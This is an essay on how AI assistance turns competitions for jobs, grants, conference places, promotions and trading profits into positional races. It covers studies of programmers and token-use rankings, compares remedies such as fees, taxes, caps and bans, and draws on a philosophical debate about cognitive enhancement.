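IJCAI tried charging authors for the work their submissions create. Under IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), each submission to the 2026 conference cost $100 unless it was a "primary paper", meaning that none of its authors was on any other submission. The fee applied to the main track, the survey track and the special tracks on subjects such as health and robotics, but not to the journal track, demonstrations, competitions or the program for doctoral students. IJCAI's call for papers, *Important Dates*, also limited each author to eight submissions.

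Under the exemption, a second paper adds more in fees than a third. A researcher who submits one paper pays nothing as long as her co-authors have no other submissions. If she submits a second, neither paper is exempt and the fees total $200. Each further paper adds $100. If a professor submits eight papers with eight different students, the total is $800, and each student's paper is charged even if that student has no other submissions. A laboratory can save money by leaving the professor off some of the papers, which hides who did the work.

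The money goes to reviewers as discounts on the conference's registration fee. IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* offers free registration to reviewers who did everything on time and took on extra papers, half off to reliable reviewers who missed some steps, and a quarter off to people who did a few reviews at short notice. Unused money goes towards the next year's reviewers.

According to IJCAI's price list, early registration for a regular non-member participant cost $1,030, so it takes more than ten submission fees to pay for one free place. If the fee had been charged on all 6,342 submissions to the 2026 conference, the money would have covered about 615 free places, but the true number must be lower because some papers were exempt.

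The fee is a simple corrective tax, but it is probably smaller than the cost it is meant to cover. Every paper gets at least two reviews, so if each takes three hours, $100 comes to less than $17 an hour, without counting the organizers' time or the further reviews for papers that pass the first stage.

A small submission fee can still discourage weak papers more than strong ones. At the 2026 conference, about 13.5 percent of submissions were accepted. For a paper with that chance, a $100 fee adds about $740 to the expected cost of an acceptance, which many researchers would pay for a publication that helps them get a job. For a weak paper with a 2 percent chance, it adds $5,000. Researchers tend to overestimate their own papers, however, which would weaken this effect. The fee is also a larger sacrifice for researchers in poor countries than for a company's laboratory.

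It is unclear whether the fee reduced submissions. The count rose 17 percent, from 5,404 in 2025 to 6,342 in 2026, but the two figures may not cover the same tracks. GI's 2026 count includes the journal and demonstration tracks, which did not charge the fee, while the tracking site does not say which tracks it counted for 2025. The 2026 conference was also held jointly with the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which may have attracted more papers. Diego Calvanese, the program chair, said that limiting submissions, partly through the fee, had helped maintain the quality of reviewing. He may be right that submissions would otherwise have grown more, since those to other AI conferences were rising quickly.

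IJCAI said it would assess the results. The number of papers each author submitted before and after the fee, and the number that qualified for the exemption, would be more informative than total submissions. Even with those figures, IJCAI could not fully separate the fee's effect from that of the limit of eight. Whatever the fee did to submissions, the discounts may have made reviewers more willing to do the work, and that willingness matters more to authors than the number of rival papers.

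### More papers can mean more knowledge

Unlike a cover letter, which is useless once the employer has filled the job, a research paper can be useful to people who never competed with its author. When two teams publish sound results on different diseases, neither result makes the other less valuable. AI adds to shared knowledge when it helps a scientist write up experiments that would otherwise go unpublished. This help is especially valuable to researchers who have good results but write slowly in English. Preprint archives have no fixed number of places, so posting a paper there takes nothing directly from anyone else.

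Whether more submissions help science depends on how good the added papers are and how well reviewers can still find the valuable ones. Suppose authors submit 1,000 papers, of which 100 are valuable, and reviewers identify 90 of those. AI then doubles the number of papers, so reviewers have half as much time for each and identify only 60 percent of the valuable ones. If the number of valuable papers has also doubled, reviewers find 120, and science is better off despite the extra work. If all the added papers are weak, reviewers find only 60, 30 fewer than before, despite reading twice as many papers.

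The pressure to publish increases the number of papers without producing more findings. At the IJCAI discussion, Anthony Cohn, another computer scientist, warned about "salami slicing", in which researchers divide one project into several minimal papers. AI makes each of these papers easier to write, but reviewers have to judge every one.

The best evidence on the value of the extra papers comes from funded research, where reviewers have already selected the projects. Qian and colleagues found that NIH grants whose abstracts showed high AI involvement led to about 5 percent more papers than those with low involvement, but not to significantly more papers among the most highly cited 5 percent in their field. NSF grants showed no significant difference in the number of papers. These figures cover only the first year or two after each grant began, and important work often takes longer to appear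 and attract citations. The additional papers could still be useful, since most scientific work builds on results that few people cite. The NIH increase is much smaller than the one Kusumegi and colleagues reported for preprints, which suggests that AI has so far sped up writing more than research.

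## AI output at work

After they are hired, workers still compete with colleagues for promotion and, during layoffs, for their jobs. Suppose ten analysts each use AI to write twice as many reports. Their manager promotes one of them and expects the higher number from everyone from then on. Clients gain if they want the extra reports, even though the analysts rank the same against one another as before. If nobody reads the extra reports, the analysts have only increased the output expected of one another.

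### Long hours at law firms

The best-known evidence of a workplace race predates AI. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) studied large law firms, where junior lawyers, called associates, hope to become partners and share in the firm's income. Sharing weakens a partner's reason to work. If ten partners split the profits equally, one who brings in another $100,000 keeps only $10,000 of it. Partners therefore want to promote people who will work hard anyway. They cannot observe that trait directly, so they look at billable hours, the time an associate charges to clients.

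As on Akerlof's assembly lines, associates then work longer than they would if partners could see how hard-working they were. Landers and colleagues found support for this in data they collected from two large firms, a small sample.

*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) offers a more favorable explanation of long hours. In its model, new associates don't know whether they would make good partners, and each task they do reveals more about them, so long hours are needed to find talented partners. As evidence, the paper shows that lawyers who leave private firms or the partnership track after about ten years work much less, even though their hourly pay often rises. But a rat race could produce the same pattern, since lawyers who are no longer competing don't need to match their rivals' hours.

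AI would affect firms differently under the two explanations. If partners treat hours as a sign of commitment, a tool that halves the work on a contract won't shorten the day, because an associate who goes home early will still look less committed than one who stays. If partners learn about associates from the work itself, AI may make each task less informative, because partners can't tell how much of the work the associate did.

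### A company that ordered twice as much code

Programmers' output is easier to count than lawyers', because software records every change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the program.

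*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

AI may not explain the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for all developers at once, and it is unclear from the data whether AI caused it. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but developers chose how much to use the tools, and productive people may use AI more.

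When a count becomes a target, people have a reason to inflate it, for example by splitting one change into two, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers produced more than twice as many new features and bug fixes. The share of changes later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but less so about defects that take longer to appear.

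The code review workload also grew, with each reviewer handling about twice as many pull requests. The company kept up partly by having people review a smaller share of all pull requests, which fell from 89 to 68 percent. Automated reviewers covered 84 percent by the end.

It was also spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, up from $42 nine months earlier. If AI accounts for the whole increase in output, that comes to about $37 for each additional pull request, without counting reviewers' time. A useful bug fix is probably worth more than that to a software company, but the number of pull requests doesn't measure how useful they were to customers.

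### From code written to software used

In a second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI tools. They also tracked new apps in online stores, including Apple's and Google's.

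| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes to code | Up 180% |
| Projects | Separate code collections a developer worked on | Up 50% |
| Releases | Numbered versions packaged for users | Up 30% |
| App usage | Downloads or ratings of all new apps in their first three months | No rise |

The first three figures measure the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The last figure compares whole app stores over time, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI on individual developers.

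The gap between commits and releases can arise without an arms race. Suppose a release takes 10 hours of coding and 20 hours of testing, reviewing and deciding what users need. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the release takes about 24 hours instead of 30, and a developer can finish about 27 percent more releases in the same time. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI-generated code and human work are poor substitutes for each other, so the human stages limit the gain.

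Developers also made more than twice as many commits per release as before. Some of that code may have improved the releases, and some may never have reached users. Unused code is a waste, but it is part of a positional race only if developers write it to stay ahead of one another.

App stores come closer to an arms race. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but users did not give the new apps more ratings in total. Only one app can come first in a search, and if people have only so much time for apps, developers may also be competing for a nearly fixed amount of attention.

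Demirer and colleagues doubt that the extra apps gave users better choices, because a growing share found almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share of new apps that got at least ten ratings within three months fell from about 21 to 14 percent. But if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more of them reached ten ratings than before, so some users may have found an app that suited them better. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, which is the kind made by the firm that ordered twice as much code.

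### What happens to the time saved

Suppose AI lets a developer make 20 changes in 80 hours instead of 160. She could work fewer hours, or she could make more changes, by choice or because her employer asks for them. If her target rises to 40 changes, she works 160 hours again. Her employer and its customers get 20 more changes, but she gains only if her pay rises or the work gets more interesting.

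At the company He and colleagues studied, there is no sign that people worked less. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The added days explain at most a fifth of the extra output, so people mostly got more done on each day they worked. The increase in days may be an overestimate, because someone who submits more changes leaves a record on more days.

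Developers might have spent the time AI saved them on more work even without the company's order to double output. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but rose as each developer began using AI. Other employers have pushed harder for AI use. He et al. cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it.

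Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, give two reasons why saved time may not become leisure. Many occupations offer only full-time work, so people who would accept less pay for a shorter week can't get one. And when one worker stays late, colleagues who want the same promotion have to stay too. Both conditions existed before AI, and together they suggest that workers often can't take the saved time off on their own. Good evidence on working hours would have to come from many employers, including some that set no target.

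### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

Some companies have measured how much AI their employees use, which is easier than measuring what they achieve with it. They usually count tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads or writes, which average about three-quarters of a word. Il Post's *Nelle aziende di tecnologia si fa a gara* (2026) describes employees showing off high token use as a mark of productivity. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), executives also promoted high use as a sign of a strong performer. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run AI, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

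A Meta employee built a ranking of token use among more than 85,000 staff, with titles such as "Token Legend" for the leaders. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the person in first place used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days. That would have cost about $1.4 million at list prices, though what Meta paid is not public. The ranking closed two days after the press reported it. Amazon also ranked employees by their activity on an AI platform, until some raised their scores by giving it useless tasks.

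Token use is a poor signal in Spence's sense. An associate who bills long hours gives up her evenings, which is harder for someone who dislikes the work. A weak engineer can leave an AI agent running overnight as easily as a strong one, and neither gives up anything to do it. A manager can therefore learn little about ability from the ranking, but everyone on it still has a reason to use more AI.

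According to Huxiu, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it considered employees' AI token use when it cut nearly 8,000 jobs in May 2026 and kept counting it while people were on sick or parental leave. The article's author also heard from a friend that some Chinese companies leave staff to buy their own AI subscriptions, at up to 2,000 yuan (roughly $280) a month.

The race can end quickly when the employer pays. In the Associated Press article that ABC News carried, a Bain consultant said that even $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total, is more than managers had planned for. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped employees' AI use and Amazon had scrapped its ranking. Each company was paying for all the employees who were competing with one another, so it had a reason to stop the race and the power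 to do it. No one is in that position when the competitors are job applicants or separate firms.

### Trading firms and product markets

Trading is the clearest case in which companies' gains from AI cancel out. Investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs has to equal the market's. If the market returns 10 percent and half the money earns 12 percent, the other half must earn 8 percent. If every fund spends 1 percent of its money on AI to beat the others, the average investor is left with 9 percent.

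Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model what happens when funds use similar AI systems trained on the same data. The systems find the same patterns in prices, and a pattern stops being profitable once enough funds trade on it. The time it takes a pattern to lose half its value is

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade without AI trading, and δ is the extra fading that AI trading causes. With θ at 0.012 a month and no AI trading, the pattern loses half its value in 58 months. Meng and Chen put this at 18 months for current levels of AI use, which implies that δ is about 0.027 a month, more than twice θ. Funds respond by investing in better AI, which makes the patterns fade even faster. When all funds use similar systems, they keep spending heavily and earn nothing extra after costs.

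The paper tests this prediction on simulated funds. The prediction also assumes that the systems are alike, so a fund with data that nobody else has could still keep an advantage. Not all the spending is wasted, because trading on better forecasts makes prices more accurate, but Meng and Chen expect funds that trade alike to make crashes more likely.

In most product markets, the gains go to customers, who are outside the competition. Suppose two firms sell similar accounting software for $50 a month, and it costs each firm $40 to provide. AI cuts the cost to $30, and competition pushes the price down to $40. Each firm still earns $10 per customer, so neither has gained on the other, but every customer saves $10 a month. Firms may also compete by adding features, which gives customers better software for the same price. Programmers at these firms may face higher targets, but the work they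 do to meet them can still benefit customers.

### A model of who can keep up

AI can also widen the gap between workers without an arms race. Hidalgo-Pérez (2026), in *The AI-Driven Skill Premium*, builds a theoretical model around "positional capital", meaning the savings, free time and job security that let a person learn new skills. Its value doesn't depend on how much other people have, so despite the name it is not a positional good.

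In the model, workers need expertise to catch an AI system's mistakes. Once the technology is mature, the benefit a worker can get from it is

β = β̄ − σ/(h + ε),

where h is her expertise, β̄ is the most that AI could add, σ is the difficulty of checking its output and ε is a small constant. With the paper's numbers, a senior worker with expertise of 0.70 benefits (β is 0.16). A beginner at 0.15 is worse off using AI (β is −1.37), because checking the output costs her more than the tool saves. The break-even point is about 0.54.

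Workers with few resources can spend at most 8 percent of their working time on learning to build expertise, compared with 50 percent for the others. Existing knowledge also loses value faster when AI improves quickly, so those who can't spare the time fall further behind, and output targets leave them less room to catch up. In a ten-year simulation, real wages fall 28.7 percent for the vulnerable group and rise 13.5 percent for the experts, and the ratio of expert to vulnerable wages rises from 1.33 to 2.12.

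Hidalgo-Pérez calculated these figures from numbers chosen to fit other research, and the studies of programmers don't show the same divide. He et al. found no significant difference between the gains of junior and senior engineers. Demirer et al. found that agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. But less active developers are not necessarily less skilled, and neither study measured wages or whether the developers were still learning.

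## When AI help is a race and when everyone gains

A programmer who doubles her output may be serving customers better, keeping up with colleagues, or both. Most other competitions that AI has changed are also part race and part useful work, and five features explain much of the difference between them. The help is AI in every case except the Korean one, where it is tutoring, mostly by human teachers.

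| Case | Is the prize fixed? | Does the effort create value besides rank? | Can effort rise without limit? | Does the evaluator still learn anything? | Does the help weaken skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tutoring in South Korea | Nearly (elite university places) | Some, if lessons teach more than exam technique | Spending can, hours cannot | Yes, from a supervised exam | No sign of it |
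| AI subscriptions for teenagers | Class rank is | Only if the teenager still does the work | Not far, since one subscription is usually enough | Less from homework, still a lot from exams | Yes if AI does the work, no if it explains |
| University grades and degrees | Top jobs nearly, A's only under a cap | Yes, when students learn | Years of study can, grades cannot | Yes, especially from supervised exams | Possibly, but the evidence is weak |
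| Cover letters on Freelancer.com | Yes, one job per post | Very little | No, a short letter can only be so good | Very little | Unknown |
| Mass job applications | Nearly, in the short run | Very little | The number sent can | Less from letters, more from interviews | Unknown |
| Grant proposals | Yes, within a year's budget | Some, when writing improves the plan | The number can, unless the funder limits it | Probably, but nobody knows how much | Unknown |
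| Research papers | Partly, since conferences can accept more | Yes, if the results are sound | The number can | Yes from the results, little from polished prose | Unknown |
| Output at work | Promotions are, sales are not | Yes, if customers want it | Code and token use can | Little from counts alone | Mostly unknown |

The last column has the most gaps because researchers have tested pupils without their AI tools far more often than they have tested workers.

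### Three outcomes

People put in more and more effort when the prize is fixed and a little more effort still improves their chances. A signal loses its value when everyone can reach the highest useful level, or when AI help closes the gap between strong and weak candidates. Extra effort produces a shared gain when its output is worth more to competitors or outsiders than the resources used to make and judge it.

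Korean tutoring is the clearest case of escalating effort. Families keep paying to raise their children's exam rank, and universities still learn which pupils do best. Ranking staff by token use was another case, until the employers paying for the tokens stopped the race. The clearest case of lost signal value is the letters on Freelancer.com, which workers now write faster. University grades have also lost signal value, though less, and mainly in courses that rely on homework.

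Mass job applications involve both escalating effort and a loss of signal value. Applicants can always send another letter, though they can't make each one much better. Grant proposals may follow the same pattern, since page limits restrict their quality more than their number.

In research papers, sophisticated prose no longer indicates careful work, but a sound result is still as useful to everyone as before. Software customers can gain from extra features, while the developers who write them work towards a higher target.

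AI subscriptions for teenagers are the hardest case to classify. Parents bid more when other teenagers used AI, which is how an arms race would start, but their average bid was less than half the subscription price. Teenagers could all gain if they use AI to learn, but if it does their homework, they may lose skill and rank lower in exams they sit without it.

### The argument that better thinking helps everyone

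Philosophers debated a similar question in the 2000s, when some students were taking Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, to prepare for exams. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, accept that an enhancement with only positional value would waste time, effort and money, because one person's gain would cause an equal loss to others. But they argue that most mental abilities aren't purely positional. A good memory is worth having even if everyone has one, and people who think better may solve problems that affect the rest of society.

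Suppose ten doctors compete for one hospital post, and all of them use an AI tutor that makes them better at diagnosis. The hospital ranks them in the same order as it would have without the tutor and hires the same person, so the gains in rank cancel out, as they did with the cover letters. But the patients of all ten doctors get fewer wrong diagnoses, even though they neither used the AI nor competed for the post.

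In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define enhancement broadly enough to include computers, the web and e-mail, so their definition would also cover AI assistance. They also include institutions such as peer-reviewed journals, which help many people think together. When peer review catches a mistake, even readers who have never reviewed a paper benefit.

Some of Bostrom and Roache's best evidence concerns iodized salt. Populations that lack iodine score 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points lower on average than others, and iodized salt costs about five cents per person a year. They cite an estimate that the cognitive benefits are worth 30 times the cost. If that estimate is based on the higher earnings of people with higher IQs, it may include some gains in rank, since a higher IQ also helps a person compete for good jobs. But even if half the benefit cancelled out once a whole population improved,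 the rest would still be worth 15 times the cost.

Bostrom and Sandberg concede that competition can force enhancements on people who do not want them, and they compare this to literacy. The pressure to learn to read is partly coercive, since an adult who cannot read has few jobs open to her, yet society does not treat literacy as a problem. Similarly, in the experiments with parents, higher bids when others use AI do not by themselves show waste. Parents would presumably also pay more for reading lessons if every other child could read. About half of the parents would rather no student had AI, which is a stronger sign of a race, since few would say the same about reading.

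### The positional reply

The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its absolute value to its holder depends on her place in the distribution. Tyssedal quotes this definition from their 2006 paper and discusses their examples, which include legal representation and health. A good lawyer is worth less to a client whose opponent has a better one. People value health mostly for its own sake, but it also gives them an edge in competing for jobs.

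A good can therefore be both valuable in itself and positional, as Brighouse (2004) acknowledges in *More on Positional Goods*. Even if clear thinking is worth having, some people may lose when others get more of it. Brighouse and Swift use this point in a qualified defense of "levelling down", which means reducing what the better-off have without giving more to anyone else. If rich families bought less tutoring, a poorer pupil would have a better chance of a university place even though her own education had not changed.

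Brighouse and Swift (2009), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, respond to an argument much like Bostrom and Sandberg's. Elizabeth Anderson had objected to levelling down because educated people are better able to serve others. Brighouse and Swift agree that educated people are better able to do this, but doubt that they will in a society where most new wealth goes to a few high earners who live apart from everyone else. They would expect the benefits to spread if taxes favored the poor, schools mixed social classes and officials took public service seriously. In their view, whether talent helps the less advantaged depends on the facts of a particular society.

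They also think that a competition can be unfair even when everyone benefits from its result. If parents' money decides who gets the best education, similarly talented children have unequal chances. But they give more weight to improving the lives of people with the worst prospects, and to close relationships between parents and children, than to equality.

Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, replies that education can increase the number of jobs. Suppose levelling down opens five jobs to less educated people but prevents employers from creating six others that those people would have got. Levelling down then harms the people it aims to help, even if only their job prospects matter. Freiman accepts that a good could still be positional in practice if growth were too slow to help the people now competing. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*,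 also rejects the case for levelling down and argues for more attention to the benefits of education that do not depend on rank.

Bostrom and Sandberg's argument holds for AI only if the help improves thinking that other people benefit from. A chatbot that writes a pupil's essay improves the essay but may leave the pupil knowing less. Bostrom and Roache warn that a drug might improve performance on one task while making people worse at untested ones, and that a gain might fade with use. AI help could have the same problems.

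Brighouse and Swift's reply applies only where prizes are hard to increase and the benefits stay with the winners. Those conditions fit elite university places in Seoul much better than accounting software, where competition passes much of the saving on to customers. The two sides disagree partly because Bostrom and Sandberg ask mainly whether society gains overall, while Brighouse and Swift ask who gains and whether the competition was fair. A good AI tutor that every pupil could afford would largely satisfy both sides.

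In *Enhancement and obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns that enhancement could become an "enhanced rat race", depending partly on how fast enhancements improve and whether people can update theirs. People can update an AI subscription far more easily than a genetic change, so they are less likely to be stuck with an obsolete tool, but they may have to keep paying for the newest one.

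### Five kinds of loss

The losses from these competitions fall into five groups: wasted effort, worse sorting, extra evaluation work, weakened skill and unequal access. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Researchers have measured how much people spend much better than how much they waste. The Korean government surveys spending on tutoring every year, but estimating how much of that spending only improves students' rank requires a model. The finding that writing grant proposals may use up as much value as the funded research produces is also theoretical.

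The direct evidence of worse sorting is that tailored letters on Freelancer.com stopped predicting good work. The estimates of the losses from worse matching, both there and among Dutch graduates, come from models.

The amount of evaluation work is easy to count, but its cost is hard to estimate. Conferences publish the number of papers they receive, and one software company's records show that each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Hardly anyone has estimated what the extra work costs or subtracted the time that automated screening saves.

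The strongest direct evidence is for weakened skill, because researchers can measure it by testing people without AI. The Turkish trial did this with random assignment. The Chinese study was much larger and followed pupils for up to 30 months, but it was not randomized. Both studied schoolchildren, and for most adult occupations economists have only models.

Unequal access to tutoring is well documented because the Korean survey breaks down spending by income. For AI, the best measurement comes from Freelancer.com, where employers more often contacted workers who had access to the paid writing tool, at least for the first two months.

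These figures cannot be added together because they are in different units (won, percentages of surplus and exam scores) and use different points of comparison. The Korean model compares parents as they are with parents who do not care how other children do, while the Freelancer.com simulation compares a market with informative letters to one without them.

Adding them could also count the same thing twice or miss a saving. Suppose AI saves applicants for a job $30 worth of writing time but leads the employer to hire someone worth $40 less to the employer. The net loss is $10. Adding the $40 to an older estimate of the time applicants waste on letters would count the time AI saved as a loss.

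Unequal access raises a different difficulty because much of its effect is to transfer gains from one person to another. If a paid tool helps one worker get a $100 job that would have gone to another, society loses only if the other worker would have done the job better, and that loss already counts as worse sorting. The transfer may still be unfair, but there is no agreed way to put a dollar value on unfairness.

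### When everyone's sensible AI use adds up to too much

People who benefit from someone's good thinking lose out when it gets worse. Based on this idea, several models from 2026 predict that people will use more AI than is good for society, even if they are not competing with one another.

Suppose an engineer can hand a task to AI, which saves her $10 worth of time but costs her $6 in lost skill. Her colleagues lose $8 because she can no longer help them with such tasks. She hands over the task because she comes out $4 ahead, but she and her colleagues together are $4 worse off. She would use AI whatever her colleagues did, whereas the mother who bought it to protect her son's class rank would have had no reason to if other children had not used it.

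*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole community's knowledge. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. She learns about both by studying, and some of the general knowledge she gains reaches others. An AI agent that recommends a portfolio removes much of her reason to study.

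Each investor makes better decisions at first, but the community adds less to its general knowledge, which everyone needs to use the advice. If people cut their effort sharply enough in response to AI, and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of AI advice only up to a point. Better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare in the model.

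Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate. Professional standards or curiosity may keep people learning. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems, and others may learn from the solutions.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats. But a private answer does not help the next programmer with the same problem unless it reaches her some other way, such as through an AI model trained on it.

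Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, shows how a gradual loss could turn into a collapse. The model concerns the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring, for example by diagnosing faults and trying out solutions. Exploration is

s = s₀ − αa,

where a is the amount of AI use, s₀ is exploration without AI, and α measures how much AI replaces exploration. In the simplest version, ability z, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes at the rate

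ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

The first part is the ability that exploration builds, and the second is the ability people lose through routine work. The constants η and ρ set their speeds. With Battu's illustrative numbers (s₀ = 0.85, α = 0.6, η = 4 and ρ = 1), a highly able group's ability settles at about 0.95 without AI and at about 0.71 when AI use is 0.5. When AI use is above about 0.58, people explore too little to sustain any ability, and it falls towards zero. If they then stop using AI, they recover only if their ability is still above about 0.05.

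The threshold comes from the assumption that ability is harder to rebuild once little of it is left. Battu acknowledges that if ability were easiest to rebuild from a low level, people would recover smoothly. The numbers are not estimates for any real occupation.

The finding that people overuse AI depends on AI replacing the effort that maintains their ability, and on people valuing that ability less than society does. People then increase their AI use until the extra output no longer makes up for the ability they expect to lose, without counting what others lose. If α is negative because AI encourages people to explore, more AI use raises their ability. They would then use too little AI, because they would ignore the benefit to others.

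*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) also assumes that AI replaces learning, and identifies three harms that users ignore. People who rely on the same AI systems can all fail at once, and society has fewer people able to check what AI produces. Higher average output also raises the benchmark that everyone has to meet, which Meng calls an arms-race externality.

This last cost is the least convincing of the three. In the model, everyone ends up exactly at the benchmark, so nobody incurs the penalty for falling short, and Meng calculates each person's AI use as if the penalty did not exist. Competition therefore raises the corrective tax in Meng's formula even though it hasn't changed what people do.

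The models also differ on who loses most. In Meng's model, more capable people use AI more because it multiplies what they can already do, and they may end up with less unaided skill than people who started behind them. In Hidalgo-Pérez's simulation, experts pull further ahead.

In another model, from *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), skill loss can lock a population into widespread AI use. More varied AI output can make this harder to reverse, perhaps because people gain less from working without AI when AI work is less uniform.

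Overuse can also occur for reasons unrelated to skill. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores the cost its automation imposes on the others through the labor market. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes earlier work in which competition between firms leads them to adopt too much AI.

The studies of pupils and students support a positive or a negative α, depending on how the learners used AI. None of them measured how much one person's skill is worth to other people. Without that figure, we can't tell whether people use slightly too much AI or far too much.

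## Taxes, caps, bans and lotteries

Governments, universities and employers that want to end a positional race usually have to act without knowing how much it wastes. Remedies differ in how much they depend on that figure and in who keeps the money or time they save.

### Taxes and fees

After AI cuts the cost of a unit of effort from $10 to $5, the ten equal rivals competing for $10,000 each supply 180 units. A corrective tax of $5 a unit brings the price back to $10 and reduces each rival's effort to 90 units. The rivals still spend $9,000 in total, but half of it is now tax revenue, and the judges have half as much to read. Each rival still gains $100 on average, so the tax does not attract newcomers, whereas a limit on effort does.

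The right tax rate equals the net harm that one more unit of effort does to everyone else. Suppose one more job application costs the other applicants $5 in expected winnings, takes $2 worth of the employer's time and gives the employer $1 worth of extra choice. The tax should then be $6 per application. If the benefit to others were larger than the harm, the right policy would be a subsidy.

Frank wants to replace the income tax with a progressive tax on what each family spends in a year, rather than set a separate rate for each arms race. *Progressive Consumption Tax* gives the example of a family of four that earns $50,000, saves $5,000 and gets a $30,000 deduction. The family pays 10 percent on the remaining $15,000, or $1,500, about half its income tax at the time. Rates on the biggest spenders would be higher than today's top income tax rates. Rich families would all build somewhat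 smaller houses, so none of them would lose rank.

Price seems to matter even to the very rich, although some critics expect them to pay the tax and spend as before. Frank (2024) argues in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things* that the wealthiest people in Manhattan rarely live in more than 10,000 square feet, though many could buy their whole building. In Houston or Cleveland, where space costs less than half as much, most of them would have more than 20,000. However, Manhattan also has few apartments of that size for sale, which may explain part of the difference.

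The tax has practical weaknesses. Cochrane (2017), in *A progressive VAT*, warns that the usual design, which exempts income from capital, gives people a reason to hide income or to pay themselves dividends instead of wages. Counting dividends as income would remove the reason to switch to dividends but not the reason to hide income. Frank concedes that the tax would increase wealth inequality because the rich would save more, so he also wants a strong inheritance tax.

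A consumption tax would have little direct effect on AI assistance, because a $20 subscription is a tiny part of a family's spending, an applicant's hours are not spending, and the tokens an employer buys are a business cost. The tax would make well-paid jobs somewhat less valuable to the people who win them, and in the contest model rivals' spending falls in proportion to the value of the prize. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat tutoring. If families could deduct it as an investment, the tax would encourage the Korean tutoring race, which the education tax modelled by Kim and colleagues would restrain.

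A tax on AI subscriptions would mostly deter people who use AI for useful work, rather than those who use it to keep up with competitors. Suppose the government adds $30 a month to a $20 subscription. An accountant who gets $45 worth of useful work out of it each month cancels, and loses the $25 a month she was gaining. A job applicant who would lose $500 by competing without AI pays the tax and keeps subscribing. Others switch to free versions or run a model on their own computers.

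A fee for entering the competition is better targeted because it does not tax productive uses of AI. IJCAI's $100 submission fee works this way. A fee for job applications would be hard on people without work, but a job site could instead take a small deposit and return it to everyone who meets the advertised requirements.

### Caps, bans and the example of doping

Under a cap, the competitors keep the savings. The limit of 90 units in the contest model saved the ten rivals $4,500, as long as nobody else could join. A cap also requires less information than a tax, since an organizer who wants to return effort to its level before AI only has to know that level.

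A ban on AI help is a cap at zero, and every competitor has a reason to break it. In the opening example, an applicant who was the only one to use AI gained $980 on average after paying for it. An employer who catches one cheat in five needs a penalty of more than $4,900 to deter her. If he catches one in fifty, the penalty must exceed $49,000, which no employer can impose on someone he hasn't hired.

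Sport has nevertheless kept up a ban on performance-enhancing drugs for decades. Athletes have good reason to accept it, because if every sprinter took the same drug, they would finish in much the same order and all would risk their health. Drugs leave traces in blood and urine, and laboratories can keep samples for up to ten years and retest them with better methods. The federations that enforce the ban also control entry to nearly every important competition, so a suspended athlete has nowhere comparable to compete. Athletes who need a banned medicine can apply for an exemption.

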